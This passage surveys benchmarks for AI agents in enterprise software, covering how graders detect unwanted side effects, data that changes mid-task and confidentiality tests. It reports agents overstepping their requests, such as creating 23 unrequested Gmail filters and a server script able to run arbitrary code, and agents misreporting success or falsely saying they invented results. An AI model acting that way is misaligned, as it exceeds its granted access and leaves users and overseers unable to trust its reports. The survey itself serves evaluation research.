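Two experiments, like the AutomationBench hints, suggest that agents have trouble planning long jobs. Adding up to 15 irrelevant but plausible functions did not lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. Giving it a plan written by a specialist raised its score from 16.7% to 55.7% in customer service and from 21.6% to 56.5% in HR. Both categories involve a single system, so the trouble with planning does not depend on crossing applications, although crossing them probably adds to it.

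Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) describes a Hybrid task in which the agent prepares for an audit by creating a folder with four documents, sharing it with two auditors, marking two IT incidents as resolved and deleting an old report. Claude Opus 4.8 needed only 4 turns because it could do many of the steps at the same time. The task meets the definition because it changes data in two applications, but the file storage steps and the incident steps don't depend on each other, so the agent never has to match a customer or carry a value between applications. A benchmark can therefore include many cross-application tasks and still test few of the difficulties of working across applications.

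The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* has barely changed since July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led with 51%. The model still leads with 51.1%, although the list now includes GPT-6.2 Astra. The best AutomationBench score rose substantially over the same period. A top score that newer models do not beat can be a sign of hard tasks, but it can also be a sign of faulty ones, for example where the grader checks for something that the instruction never mentions. Claude Fable 5 passes 79% of individual checks, so many of its failures are near misses.

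### SaaS-Bench and TheAgentCompany: real software

Simulated applications are easy to control but leave out much of the clutter of real ones. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) instead runs 23 real open-source programs of the kind that companies rent as online services ("software as a service", or SaaS). It groups them by field of work, so that each group contains applications a professional would use together, and its workflows require the agent to coordinate several of them through a browser.

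Each program runs in its own container, as in WebArena. Where no suitable public data existed, a language model generated records to fit the program. Specialists in each field reviewed the software and the data. The result resembles a real office more closely than WebArena-Pro, where more than half of the applications are custom-built, and much more closely than AutomationBench, which has no screens. Realistic screens also make the tasks longer, because moving each value between applications takes several clicks. A low score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect trouble using the browser as much as trouble coordinating work across applications.

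TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with four internal applications. Malay and colleagues point out that, unlike in benchmarks based on function calls, the agent has a browser, a terminal and the ability to run its own programs. It can therefore write a short script that collects data from two applications and compares it. The benchmark also gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, which AutomationBench's official score does not.

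Mak and colleagues reported one of the higher recent results on TheAgentCompany, 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 with only a terminal. This score averages all of the benchmark's tasks, including tasks that may need only one application. A company that wants to know whether an agent can keep its sales system and mailbox consistent would learn more from the cross-site column of WebArena-Pro or from AutomationBench's strict score.

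## Records the agent changes and the side effects of its actions

An agent that keeps a sales system and a mailbox consistent has to change records in both, and one change can trigger others. Benchmarks called "stateful" differ in how much of this they include. In some, the agent only reads data. In others, it changes records in a database, but those changes trigger nothing else. In a third group, the platform's own automations react to each change.

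### One laptop in three environments

Suppose an agent has to assign a laptop to an employee.

In CRMArena and CRMArena-Pro, the agent can only read data. If it had to assign a laptop, it would work out who should get it and reply with a name. A wrong name would fail the task but leave the laptop's record unchanged, so there are no side effects to check.

In τ-bench and CRM-Agent-Bench, the agent changes a simple database by calling functions. To assign a laptop, for example, it would call a function that writes the employee's ID into the laptop's record. Nothing else changes unless the function's code also updates it. The agent can still do damage, by assigning two laptops instead of one, for instance, but every change comes directly from a call it made.

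On a platform with automations, the same change can trigger a series of others. Companies that use ServiceNow set up business rules, short programs that run when a record changes, and workflows, which carry out longer processes. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two workflows that interact. One lowers an employee's security clearance by a level if a new device brings their total above three. The other takes away any device that requires more clearance than the employee has.

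Suppose the employee has three devices and a clearance of 2, and the laptop requires a clearance of 2. ServiceNow allows the assignment and shows the agent a success message. But the laptop is the employee's fourth device, so their clearance falls to 1, and the platform removes the laptop and any other device that requires a clearance of 2 without notifying the agent.

An agent that checks a record right after changing it may miss side effects, because a business rule may still be running in the background. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) explains that business rules can run before or after the platform saves a change, in the background, or when someone opens the record.

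Most automatic changes are harmless bookkeeping, but one action can trigger many of them. In one log from Gupta and colleagues, a single update to an IT incident led to 88 changes in four tables, most of them new entries.

In all three designs, nothing changes until the agent acts. Changes that colleagues or outside events cause are a separate difficulty.

### How graders look for unwanted changes

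AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, is an early benchmark that tests for side effects, also called collateral changes. It has 750 tasks in nine simulated consumer applications. According to Banerjee and colleagues, its tests check that the agent made every change to the data that the task requires, and no others except those the task allows.

If Δ is the set of differences between the data before and after the run, R the required changes and A the other allowed changes, the run passes when

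R ⊆ Δ ⊆ R ∪ A

An agent fails the left half if it leaves something out and the right half if it changes too much. In the laptop example, R contains the new assignment, and A might contain the time the record was last updated.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) uses the same rule. Each of its requirements also states how many records should match, so a duplicate fails the task, and any unexpected change reduces the score to zero. *E-Bench* (2026) requires the changes to match a recorded set exactly. Other benchmarks check less:

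| Condition for passing | Used by | Would it catch a second laptop assigned by mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Δ contains R | WebArena, WorkArena | No |
| Δ contains R and nothing on a list of forbidden changes | AutomationBench, CRM-Agent-Bench | Only if the list covers it |
| Δ contains R, and anything else is in A | AppWorld, Agent-Diff | Yes |
| Δ equals R | τ-bench, E-Bench, Li and colleagues | Yes |

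The stricter conditions are hard to apply on a platform with automations, because if one update causes 88 changes, the designers have to list them all or ignore some tables. Gupta and colleagues left ServiceNow's system tables out of their logs because some actions caused hundreds of changes in them.

Comparing the data before and after a run also misses some damage. If an agent assigns the laptop to the wrong employee and then corrects the mistake, the final database will be right, but the wrong employee may already have received an email. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore checks whether the user authorised every change made during the run.

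A grader that looks only for the requested change can miss other changes the agent makes. Bechard and colleagues used such graders, so they also reviewed every request to change data in about 5,800 runs. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the most common change made by the agent with MCP tools was creating a script that can run any code on the server with the privileges of the agent's login.

Some unwanted changes happen when an agent does more than the user asked. In tests by Li, Choe and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to do a one-time mailbox cleanup and created at least 23 permanent Gmail filters. Their benchmark, ClawsBench, has 24 safety tasks on which an agent scores 0 for doing nothing and gets a negative score for doing harm. The five most successful models passed 53% to 63% of the ordinary tasks and did harm in 7% to 23% of the safety runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate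 and tied for the highest rate of harm. The safety tasks were written to tempt agents into mistakes, so the rate of harm in ordinary work could be different.

### CRM-Agent-Bench: a contract for each task

Banerjee and colleagues check what the agent did as well as the records it left behind. Their 555 tasks cover nine domains, including retail, travel, payments and IT support. A simulated user makes the request, and the agent calls functions on a simulated database that starts fresh for every run. Each task has a "contract", a list of the checks that apply to it:

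| Check | Requirement | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent made the required calls, as many times as required | 529 |
| Arguments | The calls contained the right values | 493 |
| Reply | The agent told the user what the task requires | 402 |
| Target state | Certain records ended up with the right values | 180 |
| Order | The agent made certain calls in the right order | 164 |
| Forbidden calls | The agent did not attempt certain calls or use certain values | 136 |
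| Protected state | Certain records did not change | 45 |

A language model judges the replies, and programs do the other checks. A run counts as a strict success only if it passes every check in its contract.

In one task, a customer pays $15.50 through PayPal. The agent has to take the payment, send a receipt, award 155 loyalty points and log the transaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all this in its first turn. The customer then pressed it for details that its functions had not returned, and the agent wrongly said it had made up the earlier results. It later repeated the whole checkout. The checks on actions, order and reply all passed, but the customer had 310 points instead of 155, so the run failed the target-state check.

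Strict success across the sixteen systems ranged from 64.32% for GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B to 83.60% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The top eight were within three points of each other. Gemini 3.8 Flash also came first in two further rounds and averaged 85.53% over the three, but it passed only 78.2% of the tasks in all three rounds.

These scores are high partly because many of the tasks are short. Of the 529 tasks with required actions, 294 require only one. Customer support was the hardest domain, with an average score of 56.35%.

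In 650 runs, the agent's reply passed but the run failed another check. The agent left out a required call, or didn't repeat it often enough, in 508 of these runs, and changed a protected record in only three. Only 45 of the contracts protect any records, so the low count is weak evidence that agents rarely make unwanted changes.

The researchers added an unrequested $1 transfer between two accounts to a correct checkout, and the run still passed because the contract did not cover the balances. The checks also accepted a run in which the agent charged $55 three times, the last time after the customer had asked only for a receipt. Someone who reviewed 16 selected runs without seeing the checks' results disagreed with the checks only on these two. A high score therefore shows that an agent can carry out the listed steps, but is weaker evidence that it leaves everything else alone.

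### World of Workflows: consequences the agent cannot see

Gupta and colleagues built their benchmark on a ServiceNow developer instance with 55 active workflows and about 4,800 business rules. Specialists wrote ten company rules, called constraints, for the agent to follow. For example, nobody may have more than three active incidents, and an asset worth over $10,000 cannot go to someone who already has more than two assets. ServiceNow does not enforce these constraints, so a workflow can break one without triggering an error.

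The agent acts through 108 MCP tools. In one setting, it sees only each tool's response, such as a success message. In the other, it also sees an audit log that lists the table, field, and old and new values for every logged change, including changes made by workflows. The agent can't see the workflows themselves in either setting.

The benchmark has 234 tasks:

- In 50, the agent carries out a job that takes about 13 actions.
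- In 50, a model reads a finished run and has to name the broken constraint and the action that broke it.
- In 67, a model has to predict which changes a series of actions will cause.
- In 67, a model sees the changes and has to work out the actions.

The table shows results for the 50 jobs. "Clean" means that the agent reached the goal without breaking a constraint.

| Model | Goal reached, responses only | Clean, responses only | Goal reached, with log | Clean, with log |
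|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

A grader that checked only the goal would have given Gemini 3 Pro 38%, but only 6% of its runs reached the goal without breaking a constraint. The log helped every model, but about half of the jobs that Sonnet completed with it still broke a constraint. The agents struggled to keep track of records that changed several times and sometimes reported success after a workflow had undone their work.

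However, GPT-5.1's sevenfold improvement is only a rise from one clean run to seven across 50 jobs, and those jobs come from just ten templates.

Gupta and colleagues also wrote the jobs to lead agents into breaking constraints. They based them on runs designed to violate constraints, and told the agents to follow the listed steps in order. Some jobs are impossible without breaking a constraint. The agent should report this, but no model recognised any of these jobs. The results therefore show how badly agents handle hidden consequences, but not how often agents would meet them in ordinary work.

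The log made a bigger difference when models reviewed finished runs. They identified the broken constraint and its cause in 4% to 6% of runs when they saw only the tool responses, and in 24% to 42% when they also saw the log. In runs with a single broken constraint, the log raised accuracy from 10–20% to 70–80%. Runs with several broken constraints were much harder, perhaps because their logs were twice as long.

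Models were also poor at predicting changes. Gupta and colleagues divided the number of changes that appeared in both the predicted and the real lists by the number that appeared in either, and the average was 18% to 22%. No model predicted all the effects of any action. The test is strict, since "0" instead of "False" counts as a mistake, but the models also missed whole tables, such as a table of performance measurements that gains entries when an incident is created.

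Agents that saw only the tool responses could still have found the information. The tools included a search of any table, so an agent could have checked the employee's clearance before assigning another device. A company could tell its agent which workflows to expect, or give it the audit log. The log is the more expensive option, raising Sonnet's cost per job from $1.79 to $3.60, and reading it often requires special access.

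### What a larger database changes

A larger database makes a task harder in three ways. First, records are harder to find. An agent could read all 50 products in τ-bench's shop, but 32,768 support tickets at 100 tokens each would total more than three million tokens.

The second cause of unwanted changes is ambiguity. "Cancel my meeting with Sam" is safe if the calendar has one Sam and risky if it has three. *Task Success Is Not Enough* makes the general point that unwanted changes depend on the data as well as on the wording of the request.

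Third, a query can return too many records. An agent whose filter is too loose may get thousands, read only the first page and miscount them. If it then updates everything the query found, the one mistake affects all those records.

Published sizes vary widely and count different things:

| Environment | Published size |
|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | 4 customers, 9 phone lines |
| τ-bench, retail | 1,550 records in 3 tables |
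| CRMArena-Pro, business customers | 29,101 records in 25 tables |
| CRMArena-Pro, consumers | 54,569 records in 25 tables |
| DevRev | about 50,000 records |
| WebArena, shop | about 90,000 products |
| WebArena, forum | 127,390 posts |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 164 tables |

The DevRev row comes from DevRev's *Enterprise Agent Benchmark* (2026), which has 14 questions about a fictional payments company. DevRev sells an agent that it tests on this benchmark. Only about 80 records, or 0.16% of the total, matter for any one question.

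A large number of records can make a benchmark look harder than it is. DevRev's 32,768 tickets, 8,448 engineering issues and 8,704 sales opportunities are all multiples of 256, which suggests that its staff copied a much smaller set of records many times. Repetitive records are probably easier to filter out than records from years of real use.

Measuring the effect of database size alone would require running the same tasks on databases that differ only in how many irrelevant records they contain. DevRev's benchmark keeps the size fixed. CRMArena-Pro has databases of two sizes, but they belong to companies that also differ in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher there on the larger database when it got the whole question at once, and lower when it had to ask a simulated user for details.

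*LOCA-bench* (2026) comes closest to testing how the number of records in a database affects an agent. It tests models with seven lengths of environment description, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. In one task, the agent finds exam details in course announcements and emails and matches each exam to its course. But the length of the description is different from the number of records, since an agent that writes precise queries may read very little of a huge database. A company could test the effect of database size on a copy of its own data by starting with a few hundred records and adding old ones in stages.

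### When one task's changes affect the next

On WebArena, where tasks share websites, changes can also carry over between tasks. If an agent cancels orders in one task, the answer key could be wrong for a later question about who has the most cancelled orders. An agent that wrote nothing could pass a forum task if an earlier run left a correct post, because the grader reads the user's latest post.

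Zhou and colleagues noted that not every task needs a freshly reset site. A reset takes up to a minute, so restoring one site before each of the 812 tasks would add up to 13.5 hours to a sequential run. Researchers often reset less frequently. The toolkit by Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues restores the sites before testing the next agent. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) runs 108 WebArena tasks in each round and resets the sites only between rounds, so earlier tasks in a round can still affect later ones. It runs the tasks in the same order for every agent, but different agents leave different changes behind. The *Surfer 2* paper also lists leftover changes among the reasons WebArena results are hard to reproduce.

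Resetting the environment before every task prevents one task's changes from affecting the next, and it takes little compute when the environment is a small database. ClawsBench saves a copy of the data before each task. *WebHarbor* (2026), which builds copies of real websites, checks after a reset that the database matches the original byte for byte.

Researchers cannot reset a remote ServiceNow instance this way, so Gupta and colleagues wrote a clean-up program for each type of task to find and delete the data specific to that task. These programs could miss entries that workflows created in other tables, so they need the same kind of before-and-after comparison as a grader.

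## Data that changes while the agent works

Restoring the data before every task makes runs comparable, but it leaves out something that happens in every office: records change while an employee is in the middle of using them. Data that changes in this way is dynamic, and the changes have four main sources:

- Time passes. An offer expires at noon, or a support ticket becomes overdue, although nobody has touched the record.
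- Events and new requests arrive. A payment fails, or a manager sends an urgent email during a routine job.
- Other people edit the same records.
- Website owners change the prices, text and layout of live sites, usually without warning.

In a simulation, designers can script a deadline, an email or a colleague's edit and replay it in every run, but they can't control a live website this way.

### An appointment that changes between reading and writing

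Suppose a customer asks a repair company's agent for a visit on Tuesday afternoon. The agent sees in the technician's calendar that 2 pm is free. While it looks up the customer's address and warranty, a colleague gives the 2 pm slot to someone else. The agent, still relying on what it read, books 2 pm and emails the customer a confirmation.

With a static database, the colleague's booking would never happen and the agent would pass. A more careful agent that reread the calendar just before booking would get the same score but use an extra step. A static benchmark therefore doesn't reward rereading the calendar, which prevents double bookings, and slightly penalises it if the harness limits the number of steps.

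Dynamic data can reveal errors other than acting on an old reading. The agent may erase a colleague's work. If it reads a whole appointment record, changes the time and writes the whole record back, it deletes any phone number that the colleague added in between. It may also miss a cancellation that arrives after it last checked the inbox, or misjudge the time, for example by giving away a slot that it had promised to hold until noon.

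Some APIs partly prevent this by accepting the version number of the record the agent read and rejecting the change if the record has a newer version. The agent then only has to understand the error message and start again from the current record. A benchmark whose simulated API lacks this check may be harder than the real software, while one with a static database is easier than both.

### How a simulated clock works

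If the colleague's booking came at a random moment, only some agents would run into it, so luck would affect the scores. Running the environment in real time causes a similar problem, because the same model responds more slowly when its servers are busy. Many designers therefore give the environment its own clock, which moves only when the agent acts.

CoworkerBench, the simulated office built by Barres and colleagues, has a clock of this kind. Each turn of the model costs 30 simulated seconds. Here is how the appointment would go with such a clock if the designers had scripted the colleague's booking for 10:01:45:

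1. The clock starts at 10:00:00. The agent asks for the calendar, which moves the clock to 10:00:30, and sees that 2 pm is free.
2. It looks up the address (10:01:00) and then the warranty (10:01:30).
3. It decides to book 2 pm, which moves the clock to 10:02:00. The environment first carries out everything that has fallen due, including the colleague's booking.
4. The agent's request reaches a calendar in which 2 pm is taken.
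5. The agent asks the colleague to swap and chooses to wait. The clock jumps to the moment when something next reaches the agent, such as the colleague's reply.

Every agent that makes these calls in this order meets the same conflict, whether its model takes two seconds or two minutes per turn. But an agent that booked immediately after reading the calendar would do so at 10:01:00 and avoid the conflict. Scripted events happen at fixed times on the clock, when agents may be at different points in their work. Designers can instead tie an event to an action, so that the colleague books the slot as soon as the agent has read the calendar. Every agent that reads the calendar then faces the conflict, however soon it tries to book.

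Benchmark designers choose how much time each action takes. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six competing firms trade in a simulated market, and each command takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour day. When two firms act in the same minute, the environment applies their actions in a random but repeatable order. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an agent runs an online business, and different actions take different amounts of time.

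| Benchmark | What moves the clock | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| CoworkerBench | 30 seconds per model turn, however many calls it contains | 200 turns, the maximum, use at most 100 minutes |
| CoffeeBench | 30 minutes per command | 20 commands fill a day |
| E-Commerce Bench | 10 minutes to check a balance, 30 to send a message, 60 to open a store | 20 messages fill a day, but one message can go to ten suppliers |

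In CoworkerBench, most of the day passes while the agent waits, so a missed deadline usually means it did things in the wrong order or waited too long. In CoffeeBench, the agent doesn't have time for everything and has to decide what to leave undone.

Counting a fixed time for each turn also hides how fast a model is. A model that thinks for ten minutes before each turn seems as fast as one that answers at once, so its score would overstate how well it could serve a customer waiting on the phone. Barres and colleagues can count the actual response time instead, but they leave that option off when comparing models.

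### Gaia2: the clock runs while the model thinks

By contrast, *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) keeps its clock running while the model writes its response, so events can happen in the meantime. If the model's provider has an outage or limits requests, the harness pauses the clock and then adds the time the response should have taken.

The environment imitates a smartphone with 12 applications, including email, calendar, contacts and cabs, which the agent operates through 101 functions. It therefore represents personal errands more than office work. People wrote 800 scenarios, and the researchers modified some of these to make another 320, for a total of 1,120. *ARE* (2025) describes the underlying platform, which lets designers schedule events at fixed times or relative to other events.

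Two groups of scenarios concentrate on change. In one scenario about adapting, the user is going to view a property with a friend, and the agent has to update the calendar if the friend replies with a different property or time. In one about timing, the agent asks several colleagues who should order a cab, and orders one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. In both, the agent has to keep checking for replies after its first actions.

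By default, the harness notifies the agent of important events but not minor ones. This setting matters for comparisons with real work, because an agent that gets an alert whenever a calendar changes has an easier job than one that has to remember to check it.

The grader compares each change the agent makes with a reference list. The agent must make the right changes with the right values, respect any required order, and act within a set time window. It can read any amount of data. Across 450 runs labelled by hand, the grader's verdicts matched the human labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language-model judge alone.

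GPT-5 had the best overall pass@1, 42%, and Kimi K2 led the open-weight models with 21%, though newer models have long since replaced both. The 42% is a poor measure of how well GPT-5 coped with changing data, because it includes scenarios in which the agent only has to search for information or make a series of changes. GPT-5 failed on the time-sensitive scenarios.

Froger and colleagues also tested the same scenarios without the delay. According to Barres and colleagues, one model's score on the time-sensitive scenarios rose from 0.0% to 34.4% when its thinking no longer used up simulated time, so about a third of its failures came from slowness alone. A company could fix those with faster servers or a model that thinks less, but the other two thirds would remain.

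This comparison changes the agent's speed, not the data. Another part of Gaia2 comes closer to adding change to an otherwise identical task by repeating 160 scenarios with random function errors, altered function definitions and irrelevant events such as spam emails. Because the errors and events are added together, a lower score wouldn't show which caused it. Spam also tests whether an agent can ignore distractions, which is a different skill from noticing that an appointment has moved.

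A cleaner experiment would run the same task twice and make a single relevant edit to the data during only one of the runs. Froger and colleagues confirmed that their platform can reproduce τ-bench, so researchers could build this experiment from existing tasks. In Mei Davis's case, for example, the cheapest pet bed could sell out after the agent quotes its price but before she decides.

### ORGWorld: a full working day

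Real employees have to deal with changes for hours while other work is waiting. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated company environments, each covering one nine-hour workday. The agent works with nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues. The company handbook runs to 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

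Each day combines routine requests with a project that involves several departments. Only the agent's colleagues can complete the parts of the project, so the agent has to ask them, track their progress and use the results in the next step. New events arrive during the day, and the agent may have to put one job aside for a more urgent one. According to Barres et al., the colleagues say lines that the designers wrote. Scripted colleagues are easier to control than ones played by a language model, but less able to react to anything unexpected.

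Programs check the business results, the deadlines and a list of prohibited actions. The agent passes a day only if it fulfils every responsibility and does nothing prohibited.

| Models | Days passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.4% |
| Three other models | between 20% and 55.4% |
| The remaining 13 models | below 20% |

The top two scores correspond to 39 and 31 of the 56 days. With so few days, each score has a margin of error of 12 or 13 points, and the gap between them is only about 1.6 standard errors if the results are independent. The evidence that Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon are far ahead of most other models is stronger than the evidence that Fable is better than Gemini.

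Because an agent passes a day only if it handles every responsibility correctly, small differences in reliability produce large differences in score. If a day had 20 responsibilities and success on each were independent, an agent that got each right 90% of the time would pass 12% of days (0.9²⁰), and one that got each right 98% of the time would pass 67%. A model that scores below 20% may therefore still do most of the work correctly.

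The scores reflect the combined effect of new events, long hours, handbook rules and dependence on colleagues. They are good evidence of how well agents handle all of these together, but they don't measure how much harder the new events alone make the day.

An agent's harness can help it handle new events. Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, simulated 393 business events in 208 scenarios at the software company SAP. One agent received the events and passed work to as many as 200 specialist agents. The researchers added a task manager that ranks events by urgency, merges those about the same problem and can interrupt a routine job for an urgent one.

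With the task manager, urgent events waited 14% to 75% less. When several events concerned the same problem, the answers covered over 20 percentage points more of the expected content in the setup with 200 specialists. The measure doesn't penalize invented or contradictory content, so the answers became more complete but not necessarily more accurate. Still, a low score on a benchmark with many events may partly reflect a harness that feeds the model events one at a time in order of arrival.

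### Companies with a history, frozen during the test

Some benchmarks have months of company history, with old versions, answered emails and finished projects, but their data is static once the agent starts.

*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulates professional organisations in which language models play staff who assign work, review it and build on it. One simulated finance company started with 27 files and produced another 470 in 181 simulated days. The paper takes 406 tasks from 23 such organisations. Each attempt at a task starts from a copy of the files that the responsible person could see when the work was assigned, and no colleague revises those files during the attempt. GPT-6 Astra passed 74.4% of the tasks under these conditions.

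*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz et al., 2026) also uses saved copies. It simulates six months at a company and selects 120 tasks belonging to 44 employees. The tasks fall on 94 "actor-days", each of which is one employee's workspace on one date. The agent has to find out what needs doing. One email may ask for a report by Friday, for instance, while others contain requests that someone has already answered or that are for a colleague.

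The agent goes through three stages:

1. It reads the workspace and builds a profile of the employee's role and projects.
2. It lists the employee's open tasks and cites the message or record behind each one.
3. It carries out each task in a new session in which it can change the data.

A program grades the list by checking whether each entry cites the record that contains the real request. It grades the work by comparing the workspace before and after each session. A task that the agent never found scores zero.

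The 17 models scored between 0.234 and 0.698 out of 1, averaged over three runs, and they failed at different stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked 60 of the 120 tasks in a typical run, which caused 65% of its lost credit. Models in the middle of the ranking found most tasks but often didn't carry them out. The strongest models lost most of their credit while doing the work, usually in the business systems for sales, finance, HR and support. Chen and colleagues took these systems from AutomationBench, where the instruction tells the agent what to do. An AutomationBench score therefore probably overstates how well an agent would do at a company that expects it to notice work by itself, especially if the agent uses a weak model.

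AutoBuddy's tasks can interfere with one another because the agent does all of an employee's tasks for the day in the same workspace. If one task changes a record that another depends on, and the agent then fails the second task, the grader excludes that task from the score. This happened to between zero and seven tasks per run. Counting seven exclusions as failures would lower the best score only from 0.698 to about 0.66. But an employee whose records had changed would have to find out why and adjust the plan, and the grader doesn't count an agent's failures in these cases.

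*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) describes a way to build one company and view it at different times, and reconstructs a pharmaceutical company from records that a real one donated. For each test, the researchers choose a version of the company's files, a date and an employee's job. The date and job determine what the agent can see. In a check on a smaller sample company, a quality employee could not open an approval record before its effective date but could open it afterwards.

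This design could test whether an agent gives up an old answer when the facts change, by asking it the same question on two dates. Hua and Lian's experiment didn't do this, since all eight of its tasks use the same date. It tested what happens when the agent gets everything that the employee could see instead of a few files chosen by an expert. Two experts each picked files for every task, usually about nine out of hundreds. Three models then attempted the tasks in 192 runs, and the researchers scored 72 criteria:

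| | Files chosen by an expert | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria passed when the agent had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |

The agents did about equally well in both settings once they had found the evidence, so the extra files mainly made the evidence harder to find. The size of the 8.7-point drop is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points. Switching from one expert's files to the other's for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average. A benchmark's score can therefore depend on who prepared its data, even if that data never changes.

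### Live websites: real changes, expiring answers

A benchmark that uses live websites needs no simulated data, because the sites have real owners, prices and changes. AssistantBench, for example, has agents answer questions on the open web. However, an answer key that was correct when it was written may be out of date by the day of the test.

If 3% of a benchmark's answers expired each month, an agent that answered every question correctly from the current pages would score only about 69% after a year (0.97¹²). A newer, better model might then score lower than an older one tested a year earlier. Some AssistantBench tasks have also broken over time. Maintainers can recheck the answers before each round or test all agents in the same week, but both take work, and neither makes an old score comparable with a new one.

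Blocked pages are another problem, and one reason WebArena uses copies of websites, because they stop even a capable agent. They are a realistic obstacle for an agent that compares competitors' prices, so the score should include them. But a company that wants an agent to work in its own software can give it an account, so these failures are irrelevant to the job and make the score understate the agent's competence.

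Researchers also can't let hundreds of test runs order real laptops or cancel real appointments on live sites, so tests there suit looking things up much better than changing records. The case of the double-booked technician is therefore as hard to test on a live site as on a static database.

WebArena's copies avoid all three problems, but they are static. The WebArena project now includes WebArena-Infinity, which it describes as "continuous and scalable web agent evaluation in evolving environments". Evolving environments make it harder for developers to adapt an agent to a fixed set of tasks, as some did with WebArena. They also make scores from different dates harder to compare, unless researchers rerun at least one older agent on each new version to measure the change in difficulty.

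A company can combine these approaches. A scripted simulation is better for comparing agents, because each one faces the same events. A short trial on the live sites the agent will use can then reveal blocked pages and unfamiliar layouts that the simulation would not include.

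## Company rules, confidentiality and simulated people

An agent can find a free slot in the technician's calendar and still not be allowed to promise it to the customer. Employees have to follow written policies, stay within their permissions, get approval, protect confidential information and turn down some requests. A benchmark without these constraints measures only the technical part of a job, so its scores probably overstate how well an agent would do the whole job.

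### Five constraints and how to test them

A written policy is easiest to test when it changes the correct final record. In one EnterpriseOps-Gym task, the agent has to attach a help article to a support case and tag it "suggested" if the agent found it through an automated search, "resolution" if the article proved useful after staff solved the case, and "applied" otherwise. One agent found the article by searching but tagged it "resolution", and a database query caught the mistake. τ-bench and World of Workflows also test written policies.

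Permission rules limit which actions a role may take. The hardest case is when a login allows actions that the role does not, so only a written rule forbids them. Malay and colleagues include such rules, for example one that lets only team owners create private channels. In some ClawsBench tasks, the agent could give outsiders edit access to a confidential file.

Approval is another person's consent to a particular action. The final records may not show whether the agent asked first, as with Mei Davis's confirmation in τ-bench, so the grader has to check the order of messages and actions, which CoworkerBench does.

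Confidentiality is hard to test by comparing databases, because a leak may be a single sentence in an otherwise correct email. A program can search the agent's messages for the secret value but would miss a hint. CRMArena-Pro and CoworkerBench therefore use a language model as the judge.

Requests that the agent should refuse are hard to grade because an agent that does nothing can pass, as in τ-bench's airline tasks. EnterpriseOps-Gym has 30 tasks that the agent cannot or must not complete, because a tool is missing, a resource is unavailable or a policy forbids the action. The best model refused without side effects 53.9% of the time, with a margin of error of about 18 points because there are so few tasks. The score also doesn't separate noticing that a task is impossible from obeying a rule that forbids it.

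### CRMArena-Pro's confidentiality test

CRMArena-Pro's 480 confidentiality questions ask for things the agent should not reveal. For each of the two companies, there are 80 questions about each of these:

- other customers' private details, such as phone numbers or orders
- internal figures, such as the results of sales analyses
- company knowledge that outsiders should not see, such as unpublished pricing strategies.

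GPT-4o judged from each reply whether the agent had refused or at least recognised that the information was confidential. Huang and colleagues ran the test with their ordinary system prompt and again with added instructions to decline requests for sensitive information. To see how the instructions affected other work, they also compared success on two customer-facing tasks, answering questions from help articles and identifying the product a customer means. The table shows results for five of the nine models on data from the company that sells to businesses, with the agent given the whole question at once.

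| Model | Refused, ordinary prompt | Refused, with instructions | Task success, ordinary prompt | Task success, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, no model refused more than 2.9% of the questions, even in conversations with a simulated user. But that prompt contained no rule about declining questions, and the researchers also used it for the main tasks, where an agent earns points for answering questions about internal sales data. The results with instructions to decline are more relevant to a company, because it can easily state the rule, but they are still poor. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about three quarters of the questions it had been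 told to decline.

Huang and colleagues conclude that protecting data often lowers task success. Their evidence is weak when the agent gets the whole question at once, since only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o lost more than a point and the average loss across the nine models was 0.8 points. In conversations, seven of the nine models scored lower, and the average loss was 2.5 points. Each score comes from about 200 questions, so chance could explain many of the individual changes. The instructions to protect data also worked less well in conversations, where GPT-4o mini refused 47.9% of the questions, compared with 62.9% when it got the whole question at once.

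All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer tests also make the agent's decision more realistic by putting the secret next to something the customer is allowed to know. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer asks an ordinary question, and the record containing the answer also contains a confidential value, such as the company's estimate of how likely the customer is to leave. The agent must answer without revealing that value or denying that it exists. Two tasks add a written rule about a renewal risk score. In one, staff must keep the score internal. In the other, the company now shares it with customers, so an agent that always refuses fails.

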